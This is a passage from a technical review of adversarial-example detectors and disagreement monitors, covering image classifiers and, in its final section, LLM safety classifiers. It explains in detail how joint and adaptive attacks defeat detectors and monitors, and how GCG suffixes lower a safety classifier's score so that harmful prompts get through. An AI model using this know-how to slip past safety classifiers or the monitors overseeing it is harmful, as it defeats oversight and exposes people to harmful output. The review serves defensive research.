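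| Detector on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10: 81% detected, 28% false alarms | Defeats it; distortion up 34% |
| Unusual minor patterns in the image | Works on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Evades it by leaving those patterns alone |
| Classifier that uses only the image's main patterns | Not tested separately | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Main patterns in the inner layers | First stage: 56–62% detected, 37–40% false alarms | Not needed |
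| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | No difference found | Not needed |
| Distance from training images in the last hidden layer | Works on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Digits: evades it; distortion up 86% |
| Random changes to the network (dropout) | 75% of digits and 95% of CIFAR-10 attacks detected | 98% succeed; distortion up 80% on digits, about fivefold on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image | Undoes 80% of attacks that only just succeed | Evades it with no extra distortion |

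The detectors of Gong et al. and Grosse et al. did badly on CIFAR-10 even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and catching 70% of those attacks meant flagging 40% of clean images. Metzen et al.'s detector still caught 99% of the simpler attacks, so testing only on those would have hidden the problem. Evading it also took only a tiny distortion, equivalent to changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by about one brightness step.

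An attacker did not need the detector's weights either. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one copy of the extra-class model on each half, and attacked one copy using only the other. They succeeded 98% of the time. In a similar earlier test by Grosse and colleagues, the JSMA attack succeeded at most 6.7% of the time on handwritten digits and up to 35.8% on Android malware. The difference from Carlini and Wagner's result shows how much the choice of attack matters. Grosse and colleagues now acknowledge in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks can defeat the extra class.

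One apparent signature of adversarial inputs was an accident of the data. A detector that looked for unusual minor patterns worked on handwritten digits because the pixels at the edge of a digit image are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks made them slightly brighter. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged, and CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and concluded that "no known intrinsic properties" separate adversarial inputs from normal ones. They found that detectors built from a second neural network were the least effective. The detector based on dropout was the hardest to evade, and on images of digits the changes needed to evade it were close to visible. These experiments are strong evidence against the ten detectors, but they can't rule out a distinguishing property that nobody has found.

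Grosse and colleagues argued that adversarial inputs must differ statistically from the training data, because the classifier would otherwise get them right. This argument shows that the two groups differ, but not that a detector can find the difference without knowing the correct labels. Ordinary misclassified images also differ as a group from correctly classified ones, but Sperl and colleagues could not train an alarm model to detect the misclassified ones.

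Metzen and colleagues explain the early successes more modestly. Many different perturbations can fool a network, but each attack method selects from them in a fairly regular way, and a detector can learn that regularity. An attacker who also takes the detector into account when computing perturbations will select different ones.

### Training the detector against its own attacker

Metzen and colleagues had already seen this problem in their own experiments. They built an attack that follows two gradients at once, one that raises the classifier's loss and one that raises the detector's. A setting σ between 0 and 1 divides the effort:

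(1 − σ) · J_cls + σ · J_det

With a budget of one brightness step and σ at 0.3 or 0.4, classifier accuracy fell below 30% and the detector did little better than guessing.

Their remedy resembles adversarial training. They made new altered images throughout the detector's training, using its latest weights and a random σ each time, instead of preparing the images in advance. The resulting detector was more than 70% accurate whatever σ the attacker chose. This is an improvement, but guessing gives 50%, and the attacker in the test used the same method that the detector had trained against. Carlini and Wagner defeated a version without this extra training, so their result doesn't show how well the training works.

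Sperl and colleagues tested their alarm model against Carlini and Wagner's combined attack. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, with 62% more distortion than an attack on the unprotected model. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 84.1% of the time, and the average distortion rose from 0.14 to 5.06. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this equals changing every value by about 23 brightness steps, which people would probably notice.

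This looks like the best result for any trained detector here, but a poorly chosen attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector also used a combined classifier, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They then averaged the loss over several randomly changed copies of the network, and 98% of attacks succeeded. Sperl and colleagues reused an attack designed for other detectors, and an attack designed for theirs might need much less distortion.

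### Checking a batch of inputs

A group of altered images may look abnormal even when each image looks normal. Grosse and colleagues tested this with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of two sets of inputs after a mathematical transformation. Their test needed no examples of attacks. On handwritten digits, it reliably detected sets of 50 fast-gradient-sign inputs and 100 JSMA inputs, but it missed an attack on decision trees even in sets of 500. When Carlini and Wagner used their own attack, the test failed to detect 100 altered digits or 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 photographs.

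Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *USAD* that MMD measures the wrong property, because an attack may change the spread of the inputs while barely moving their average. Their detector computes two scores by comparing each batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using features from the protected model's last hidden layer.

The first score is the squared difference in spread between clean images and the new batch, where spread is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images' features. If similarity runs from 0 to 1, and clean pairs average 0.7 while pairs in the new batch average 0.5, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5 and the score is 0.04. For the second score, USAD adds random noise to each image several times and measures how the features scatter. Adversarial inputs often lie close to a boundary between classes, so their features may respond differently to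 noise.

USAD combines the scores and sets its threshold by shuffling. It pools the clean reference images with the new batch, divides them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recomputes the combined score. It repeats this many times and raises an alarm only if the real score is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones. This limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches if the reference images are representative.

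USAD performs much better on CIFAR-10 than earlier batch tests. With a PGD budget of 4/255, it flagged every batch of ten adversarial images, while a recent MMD test flagged 29%. Zhou and colleagues also designed a version of PGD to fool the classifier and lower USAD's score at the same time. USAD still flagged 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20. The noise-based score was important here, because the detection rate with the spread score alone fell from 100% to 18.6% on batches of ten.

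However, an attacker can hide adversarial images among those of normal users. In batches of 50 images, USAD raised an alarm 90% of the time when 20 were adversarial, but only 35% of the time when ten were. The test is unlikely to catch someone who needs just one altered image to get through. An alarm also applies to the whole batch, so the operator still has to find the altered images. With ten images per batch, a 5% false-alarm rate means an average of one false alarm for every 200 clean images.

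### Checking how the model reached its answer

Most of these methods look for odd activations, but an attacker may be able to produce normal-looking ones. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, don't use activations. They test whether the model handles a new input the same way it handles inputs the operator already trusts.

The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the loss on a set of trusted inputs and on the new input, using the model's original answer as the label. If the model relies on the same inner workings for both, the losses should rise and fall together. The method flags the new input if the correlation is low.

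They tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted during training and set off by a trigger. On image models, the method averaged 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards blocking the backdoor without losing accuracy on clean images, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. On language models, its AUC was at least 0.98. One of those models had been trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, and the method still scored 1.00 on it, compared with 0.91 for the best of four such detectors.

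There is much less evidence on adversarial inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran PGD images through a backdoored CIFAR-10 model and plotted the correlations. Within each class, the adversarial images formed a separate cluster from the clean ones. They call this result preliminary, and the plot does not give a detection rate. Their main experiments also do not include an attack designed to produce normal correlations.

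The method's success with backdoors may not carry over to adversarial perturbations. The proposed explanation for that success is that a backdoor has to rely on parts of the model that hardly affect its clean predictions. But Ilyas and colleagues showed that an adversarial perturbation can exploit fragile features that the model also uses on clean images, and the losses might then correlate quite well. The method is also slower than reading activations, because it has to run the model many times and compute gradients.

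### Attacks the detector has not seen

Trained detectors often fail on attacks that differ from their training examples, and the failures are lopsided. These are the shares of adversarial inputs that two of the early detectors caught:

| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign, budget 0.03 | Same attack, budget 0.1 | 100% |
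| Gong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign, budget 0.03 | Same attack, budget 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Grosse and colleagues, digits | JSMA | Fast gradient sign, budget 0.275 | 96.6% |
| Grosse and colleagues, digits | Fast gradient sign | JSMA | 9.6% |

A detector trained on small perturbations usually recognises large ones too, but one trained on large perturbations misses small ones. Metzen and colleagues found the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, their detectors also generalised from the stronger iterative attack to the fast gradient sign method, but not the other way round.

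Differences in strength do not fully explain why a detector trained on one attack can fail on another. Gong and colleagues found that detectors trained on either JSMA or the fast gradient sign method failed on the other, whereas Grosse and colleagues had trouble in only one direction. Training on both attacks solved the problem for Gong and colleagues, but developers can train only on attacks they know about.

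The strongest attack Sperl and colleagues tried was Carlini–Wagner. Across alarm models trained on different attacks, the average F1 score for detecting it on CIFAR-10 was only 0.50, which is worse than flagging every input. This suggests they are wrong to argue that their method will most likely detect future attacks as well.

Clean inputs can also differ from the training data. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) trained a detector on simulated particle collisions and ran it on real ones recorded at the CMS experiment. At strict thresholds, the detector recognised only about 80% of the real, unaltered events as clean.

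A new attack is a problem for a disagreement monitor that compares labels only if it transfers to the second model. Monitors that learn an alarm rule from two models' outputs fall between label comparison and a second model trained to recognise perturbations in their vulnerability to new attacks. The bi-model detector of Monteiro and colleagues worked well against gradient attacks it had not trained on, but an attack built to transfer can also defeat this kind of monitor, as ZQ-Attack did with speech recognisers.

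The two kinds of monitor may miss different attacks. Small perturbations that only just change the protected model's answer are the hardest for many trained detectors to catch, but they often leave a second model's label unchanged. Larger perturbations are more likely to push both models to the same wrong label, but they are the easiest for a trained detector to catch. Using both monitors could therefore catch attacks that either alone would miss, though an attacker who knew about both could optimise a perturbation against them together.

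## What happens when the attacker knows about the monitor?

An attacker who knows about the monitor can search for a perturbation that fools both models, instead of relying on one that fools the first model to transfer to the second. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for such adaptive attacks to be designed after the defence is complete and restricted only by limits set in advance, such as the perturbation budget.

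A low transfer rate is little protection against an attacker who knows about the monitor. The rate measures how often a perturbation chosen without regard to the monitor also fools it. Many other perturbations fit within the same budget, and some may fool both models.

### One input that fools both models

In the earlier example with two linear models, the protected model, A, has weights (2, 1, −1, 1), and the monitor, B, has weights (1, −2, −1, 1). Both give the input (0, 0, 0, 1) a score of +1, which means "panda", and a negative score means "gibbon".

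To fool A alone, the attacker moves each input value in the direction opposite to the sign of A's weight on it. With a budget of ε, this lowers A's score by 5ε, so a budget just over 0.20 is enough.

To fool both, the attacker can start with the three values on which the models agree. Lowering the first and fourth and raising the third reduces both scores. The models disagree only about the second value. If it changes by d, the scores are:

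A's score = 1 − 4ε + d

B's score = 1 − 3ε − 2d

Both are negative when d is below 4ε − 1 and above (1 − 3ε)/2. Such a d exists only if ε is greater than 3/11, or about 0.27. The budget of 0.3 is therefore enough to fool both models, even though the attack on A alone failed on B:

| Attack with a budget of 0.3 | Change to the second value | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A alone | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
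| On B alone | +0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| On both | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The monitor still helps a little. It raises the budget the attacker needs by about 36%, and an attacker with a budget of 0.25 can fool either model alone but not both at once.

### The joint objective

Real classifiers are too complicated to solve this way, so the attacker takes repeated small steps that increase a weighted sum of the two losses:

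maximise α · J_f(x′, y) + (1 − α) · J_g(x′, y), with no pixel changing by more than ε

J_f is the protected model's loss, J_g is the monitor's, y is the correct label and α sets the weight of each loss. To get past a monitor that compares labels, the attacker can instead choose a wrong label t and minimise the same sum with t in place of y. If this works, both models output t.

Whether the attack succeeds can depend on how the attacker weights the two scores. In the linear example, attacking the plain sum of the scores is identical to attacking B alone, so A still outputs "panda". Giving A more than twice B's weight makes the attack identical to attacking A alone. No fixed weighting singles out the +0.1 that fools both models, but the attacker can find it by always lowering whichever score is higher.

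*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) uses this kind of worst-case goal because an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. It also proves that finding the best joint attack is in general NP-hard, even for linear classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof requires the number of classifiers to grow with the size of the input, so it doesn't show that a system with a single monitor is hard to attack.

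### A joint attack on a transformer and a convolutional network

Attacks transfer poorly between vision transformers and BiT, the large convolutional networks in the transfer study by Mahmood and colleagues. They tested whether an attacker with both models' weights could fool them together. Their self-attention gradient attack (SAGA) combines the two models' pixel slopes at every step:

G = α_C · ∇ₓJ_C + α_T · φ ⊙ ∇ₓJ_T

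C is the convolutional network and T is the transformer. The map φ estimates how strongly each pixel contributes to the transformer's attention layers, and ⊙ multiplies φ by the slopes pixel by pixel. The attacker then changes each pixel's value by a small step in the direction of the sign of G.

SAGA succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and 91.8% on ImageNet. The budget was about 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 16/255 for ImageNet. Each defence paired a ViT-L-16 with a BiT network and chose one at random to answer each input.

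The system had looked much safer based on transfer rates. On ImageNet, an ordinary attack on the transformer fooled it every time but fooled the BiT network 26.3% of the time, an average success rate of about 63%.

The result depended heavily on the weights. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, the BiT network labelled only 0.1% of the altered images correctly, but the transformer still got 94.9% right, so it would have looked like an excellent monitor for BiT. When Mahmood and colleagues raised the transformer's weight to 0.9998, its accuracy fell to 27.3% and BiT's rose to 24.7%. Replacing BiT with a ResNet-164 did not help, since a tuned attack left both models about 15% accurate.

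*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) describes how a test can overstate the robustness of a system that chooses a model at random. This happens when the test uses an attack method that can miss a perturbation that exists.

### Do both models give the same wrong label?

SAGA's success rates don't show how often it would get past a disagreement monitor. When a system picks one of two models at random, the success rate is the average of the two models' error rates. An image that fools only one model therefore counts as half a success, although a monitor that compares labels would flag it.

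The separate accuracies do limit how often both models can be wrong on the same image. If one is wrong on 72.7% of images and the other on 75.3%, they must both be wrong on at least 48.0% and at most 72.7%. These are the limits for each collection, in per cent:

| Images | Transformer wrong | BiT wrong | Both wrong, at least | Both wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.7 | 75.3 | 48.0 | 72.7 |
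| CIFAR-100 | 83.3 | 85.5 | 68.8 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet | 86.7 | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 |

The ImageNet accuracies imply an average success rate of 87.3%, somewhat below the 91.8% in the paper's main text.

A label comparison would miss only the images on which both models give the same wrong label. Mahmood and colleagues did not report how many there were, and SAGA is not designed to produce them, because it only pushes each model away from the correct label. Anywhere from zero to 72.7% of SAGA's images could therefore get past the monitor on CIFAR-10. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), which extends SAGA to more kinds of defence, uses a stricter test that counts an attack as successful only if every model is wrong, but the wrong labels can still differ.

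Mahmood and colleagues considered flagging every disagreement but decided against it because such systems typically flag many clean images. That is a good reason on ImageNet, where the two models are about 85% accurate and could disagree on up to 29% of clean images, but a weak one on CIFAR-10, where this pair can disagree on at most 2.2%.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) provide better evidence about matching labels in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked a system made up of one general digit classifier and 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the ten digits. The system treats an input as suspicious when the classifiers disagree. It is fully confident in a digit only when the general classifier and all ten specialists trained on that digit agree.

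He et al. chose a wrong digit at random for each image and added up the losses of the eleven classifiers that could output it. On every image they tried, the attack made all eleven give that digit. Fooling them all took an average perturbation 81.2% larger than fooling a single classifier.

The classifiers in that system were small and handled only handwritten digits, so fooling both models could be harder with a modern transformer and convolutional network, or when the outputs are more complex. Chen and colleagues found that even when an attack on one driving model transferred to another, the objects in the two models' outputs still differed.

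### Defeating feature squeezing

Feature squeezing compares a model's answer on the original picture with its answers on simplified copies. Xu and colleagues tested it mainly against attackers who did not know about it. They expected it to make an adaptive attack considerably harder but said this needed more research.

He et al. attacked a version of the monitor that used two kinds of simplified copy, one with fewer colours and one smoothed with a median filter. The attack followed the gradients for the original and smoothed pictures together. Reducing the number of colours removes the gradient, so they checked the alarm score as the attack progressed and kept only images that scored below the threshold.

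They succeeded on every image they tried, from samples of 100 per collection with the misclassified ones removed. These are the average lengths of the perturbations, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Defence | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colours | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median smoothing | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Both, with the alarm | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, a change of length 0.601 is equivalent to shifting every colour value by about three brightness steps. The average alarm score was 0.168 for the altered images and 0.225 for the clean originals, so a lower threshold would have flagged clean images first.

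The combined defence appears easier to defeat on CIFAR-10 than colour reduction alone. An attack on the combined defence has to meet more conditions, so it should be at least as hard. The attack on colour reduction was therefore probably not the best possible one.

The defence did better on digits than He and colleagues suggest. A perturbation of length 4.76 is equivalent to changing every pixel by 17% of the full brightness range, which people would probably notice, though He and colleagues call the perturbations "still very small". They also did not test non-local smoothing, which Xu and colleagues added to their strongest versions for colour photographs.

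### Combining weak detectors

An adaptive attacker has to evade every detector a system runs, but adding detectors may not be enough to stop the attack. Warren He and colleagues built a system that raised an alarm if any of three detectors did. Two were the trained detectors of Gong et al. and Metzen et al., and the third measured how far an image's features are from those of the training images.

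Carlini and Wagner had already defeated each of the three detectors separately in their study of ten. He et al. attacked the three together, using the same merged classifier with the highest of the three detectors' scores as the alarm score. The average perturbation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, still too small to see.

One reason is that attacks transferred between the detectors. Although the detectors used different inputs and methods, images made to evade Metzen et al.'s detector also evaded Gong et al.'s 51% of the time and the distance-based one 92% of the time.

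*A Few Large Shifts* gives a more favourable example. Its detector combines two scores that measure inconsistencies between a network's layers. Against an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the system kept a robust accuracy of 33.7% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with about 17% using either score alone. About two-thirds of attacks still succeeded against the combined scores, and the figures come from the detector's own designers.

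### Defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tested it against an attack designed for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Nearly all had passed such a test, but the team substantially weakened every one using known techniques.

Three of the defences combined several image classifiers, and none retained much accuracy on CIFAR-10:

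| Defence | How it combines models | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Each network answers a yes-or-no question, and the answers form a code for the class | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Networks learn to differ in the scores they give the wrong classes | 48% | 0% |
| EMPIR | Three networks with different numerical precision take a majority vote | 13.5%, at a larger budget | 1.5% |

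The original test of ensemble diversity failed for a mundane reason: the attack had stopped too early. It took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues improved it in stages, with a budget of 0.01:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
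| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

The different attack began with a heavily altered image that the system already got wrong and moved it back towards the original.

The designers of the ensemble diversity defense trained its networks to differ, which makes it a useful case for anyone choosing a monitor. The training probably made it harder for a weak attack to fool the group, but a longer search still found perturbations that fooled it.

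The error-correcting codes looked strong because the software applied several logarithms and other functions in a row, causing numerical problems that left the attacker with unreliable gradients. Removing the unnecessary steps exposed the weakness. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether the system would be more robust if it rejected every input whose answers did not exactly match a code, which would make it more like a disagreement monitor.

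Averaging the three networks' scores was enough to attack EMPIR. Equal weights may have worked better here than in SAGA because the networks were so alike. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports a similar result for systems that choose a network at random. When the networks shared an architecture, standard PGD produced images that fooled all of them. A more diverse group resisted PGD, but the stronger AutoAttack was still very effective.

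### A monitor that checked the predicted label

One of the 13 defences resembled a disagreement monitor. It used an ordinary classifier and one adversarially trained detector for each class. The classifier assigned a label, and the system rejected the image if that label's detector gave it a low score. Han and colleagues use a similar rule, which measures how little confidence the monitor assigns to the protected model's label.

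Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to withstand their attacks. Its designers had tested the whole system with an attack made for it, but the attack's objective wasted part of the perturbation budget. After fooling the classifier, the attack optimised for higher detector scores on any wrong class, although only the score for the classifier's chosen label mattered.

The new attack picked one wrong label at a time and pushed both the classifier and the matching detector towards it. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this cut the system's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. A version that classified images using the detectors alone fell from 55% to 37%. This 37% is the best result here for any defence that relies on detectors, but ordinary adversarial training did better.

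An attack designed for a defence can still be a bad test of it. Many researchers reused adaptive attacks that had worked on earlier defences without changing them enough for the new one. Others added so many terms to the loss that the attack no longer made steady progress on any of them. One detector's designers attacked it using a loss with four terms. Tramèr and colleagues instead used a simple search between the clean image and a strongly adversarial one, and reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without triggering the detector.

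Language models are starting to automate adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues concluded "cannot be automated" because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published image defences on their own. One agent broke 75% of simplified, homework-style defences but only 13% of real ones. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Newer models are much better at programming and would probably break more, so a defence that is safe only because few people have the skill to attack it may not stay safe for long.

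### A recent re-test and a mistake in the attack

A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines many answers from one network. It feeds the network noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions and attaches classifiers to different layers. A rule called CrossMax then combines their scores while limiting the influence of any one very confident classifier.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-tested the defense with perturbations of up to 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Their own attack reduced it to 11% and 14%.

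Most of the difference came from working around CrossMax and the random noise, which made the gradients unreliable. The team attacked a version that took a simple average instead of CrossMax, then ran the altered images through the real system. They also averaged the gradients over many random copies. The defence's accuracy under AutoAttack had therefore mostly reflected the difficulty of finding images that would fool it, rather than a lack of such images.

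The first version of this re-test reported accuracy close to zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded its own limit on how much it could change a picture. It ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round allowed a change of 8/255 from the previous round's picture instead of from the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the 11% and 14% come from the corrected attack. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

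Fort, who helped design the defence, reports preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that uses all 54 network layers. He also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures of the defence. When he showed a lecture audience an altered picture of a house and a short list of classes, most people chose "road", as the model had. But he showed only two such pictures, which can't explain most of the lost accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues found other perturbations with no visible meaning.

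This defence gets all its answers from one network, so a separate monitor might do better. The re-test is still a warning about monitors with complicated alarm rules, because such a rule can stop a standard attack without making the system much harder to fool.

### When the attacker doesn't have the weights

All these joint attacks need the gradients of every model or a close substitute for them. Mahmood and colleagues also tested the transformer and BiT pair against two black-box attacks, and this time the pair helped considerably.

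The RayS attack repeatedly changes the picture and uses only the label the model returns. With 10,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy to 14.5% for ViT-L-16 on its own and 3.7% for BiT-101x3 on its own. Using the two models together raised accuracy under attack by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet, compared with a single model. Average accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.2%, 92.8% and 85.4%, respectively.

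In the second attack, the attacker had all the CIFAR-10 training images and asked the system to label them. The attacker then trained a substitute model on those labels and attacked the substitute. The pair still classified 57% of the altered images correctly, 26.2 percentage points more than a single model.

Some of this benefit may come from choosing a model at random, which a disagreement monitor does not do. RayS needs consistent labels, but with random selection the same picture could get different labels from the two models. Tramèr and colleagues note that similar query attacks do poorly against randomised defences in general. With a disagreement monitor, the protected model always supplies the label, so the attacker gets clearer feedback.

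Xu and colleagues point out that a detector can also catch unsuccessful attempts while the attacker is still searching, which lets the operator identify the account responsible. The operator has many chances to notice an attack that needs thousands of queries. Limiting queries per account would make both of these black-box attacks harder, although an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.

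Keeping the monitor's identity secret also helps, because attacks crafted on a substitute model work much better when the substitute resembles the target. In a smaller test, Mahmood and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of the training data and used different substitutes to attack ViT-L-16. Attacks crafted on a smaller transformer with the same pre-training cut ViT-L-16's accuracy to 53.0%. Accuracy fell only to 92.4% when that smaller transformer had no pre-training, and to 84.4% when the substitute was VGG-16, a convolutional network.

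Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, studied secrecy on a larger scale, with nine transfer attacks and 181 image models. They tested whether attackers benefit from knowing that the target is defended, for example by adversarial training. On average, attacks worked best when the attacker's substitute model and the target were both defended or both undefended.

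Correctly guessing whether the target was defended helped much more when it was ordinary. Against ordinary CIFAR-10 models, ordinary substitutes reduced accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best defended substitute did. Against defended models, even the worst defended substitute reduced accuracy more than ordinary ones did, but only by 4.6 points. On ImageNet, the two differences were 25 and 1.7 points. The results for ordinary targets seem to conflict with *Defense That Attacks*, which found that attacks made using adversarially trained networks transferred better.

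Fenaux and colleagues did not test monitors, but the same reasoning probably applies to them. An attacker who doesn't know whether there is a monitor, or which model it uses, has to guess what to include in the joint attack. Guessing is easier if the operator uses an unmodified public model, because the attacker can download the likely candidates and attack several at once. If the operator instead trains a private monitor, the attacker has to rely on transfer or queries, but could mount a direct joint attack if the monitor's weights leaked.

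## Can disagreement catch attacks on the safety classifiers of language models?

Many companies that run chatbots put a safety classifier in front of the language model. The classifier scores each prompt from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe, and the system blocks prompts that score above a threshold such as 0.5. To get an answer to a harmful request, an attacker first has to keep the prompt's score below that threshold.

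Two safety classifiers can disagree about an altered prompt, just as two image classifiers can disagree about the altered panda image. But each safety classifier outputs only one number, so the attacker doesn't face the harder task of controlling a long output on two models, and the monitor loses that advantage.

### How a suffix lowers the score

The best-studied attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, a short string that usually looks like nonsense to a person. The attacker starts with an arbitrary suffix and computes the gradient, which estimates how the classifier's score would respond to changes in it. An attacker can't change a token (a word or piece of a word) slightly, as they can a pixel, so they use the gradient only to shortlist promising token swaps. They then run the classifier on the shortlisted versions, keep the one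 that scores best for them, and repeat.

Unlike an image perturbation, a suffix doesn't need to be subtle, because usually nobody reads the prompt before it reaches the model. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues make this point in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) and propose limiting the attacker's computation rather than the size of the change. They estimate that existing text attacks need five to six orders of magnitude more computation than image attacks.

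The harmful request is still there in plain words, so a second model that ignores the suffix can recognise it.

### When suffixes transfer between language models

Most research on suffix transfer concerns chat models, where the suffix is meant to stop the model from refusing. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 suffixes on each of four chat models. They tested the suffixes on other prompts and, for two of the models, tested each model's suffixes on the other model.

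They explain transfer using a "refusal direction". This is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, written v. Earlier work had found that adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests and that subtracting it makes the model refuse less. Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix moved a prompt away from refusal:

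push = (activations without the suffix − activations with it) · v

Suffixes with a larger push worked on more prompts in all four models. The similarity in meaning between the original prompt and the new one mattered much less. When the team changed the attack to reward a larger push, the share of prompt and suffix combinations that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, although too large a reward made the attack less successful.

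Transfer was again asymmetric. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more thoroughly safety-trained of the two. Transfer from Qwen to Llama was too rare for them to determine what caused it.

Similarity between two models' internal representations also helps predict transfer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, on all 380 pairs of 20 open-weight models. Pairs that represented ordinary prompts similarly always had high transfer. Some dissimilar pairs did too, so low similarity does not guarantee that a monitor is safe from transferred jailbreaks.

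Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found that the relationship between model similarity and attack transfer depends on whether the two models belong to the same family, such as Llama or Mistral. Within families, similarity correlated strongly with the transfer of GCG suffixes (a rank correlation of 0.91). Between families, the correlation was weakly negative (−0.34). An operator choosing between monitors from other families would therefore learn little from their similarity to the protected model, and should measure transfer directly.

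Attacks can transfer well between chat models. In the same study, suffixes made on other models succeeded against Mistral-7B 36% of the time. Wertheizer and colleagues cut this to 1.1% by training Mistral to represent harmful prompts differently from another model. They did this to protect chat models, but similar training might also produce a better monitor.

There is less evidence on safety classifiers, but it is more favourable to a monitor. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 on 50 suffixes that had fooled a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model. Some lowered Llama Guard 3's score, for example from about 0.99 to 0.81, but none brought it below 0.5. With only 50 attempts, the true share of such suffixes that also fool Llama Guard 3 could still be as high as 7%.

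### Comparing the scores of two classifiers

Leong's main experiment protected the DeBERTa classifier, which has 86 million parameters, and used three other classifiers as monitors. One monitor, Text-Moderation, has the same architecture and size as DeBERTa. Leong fine-tuned both on the same collection of safe and unsafe prompts, but Text-Moderation had already been trained to sort text into nine moderation categories. The other two monitors, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and Google's ShieldGemma (9 billion), are large language models adapted for safety classification.

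The alarm score is the absolute difference between DeBERTa's score and the monitor's. Leong set each monitor's threshold at the 95th percentile of this difference on clean inputs, so about 5% of clean inputs set off an alarm.

Leong attacked DeBERTa with 100 prompts, and 49 ended with a score below 0.5. DeBERTa had already scored two of these below 0.5 before the attack, so the attack itself succeeded 47 times. The detection results cover all 49:

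| Monitor | Flagged, out of 49 | Share flagged | False-alarm rate implied by the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 37 | 75.5% | About 5% |
| Text-Moderation | 46 | 93.9% | About 5% |
| Text-Moderation or Llama Guard 3 | 48 | 98.0% | 5–10% |
| Any of the three | 48 | 98.0% | 5–15% |

The last column gives ranges because Leong did not adjust the thresholds when combining monitors. If two monitors never raise false alarms on the same input, their false alarm rates add up. Adding the second monitor caught two more attacks, with up to twice as many false alarms, and adding the third caught no additional attacks.

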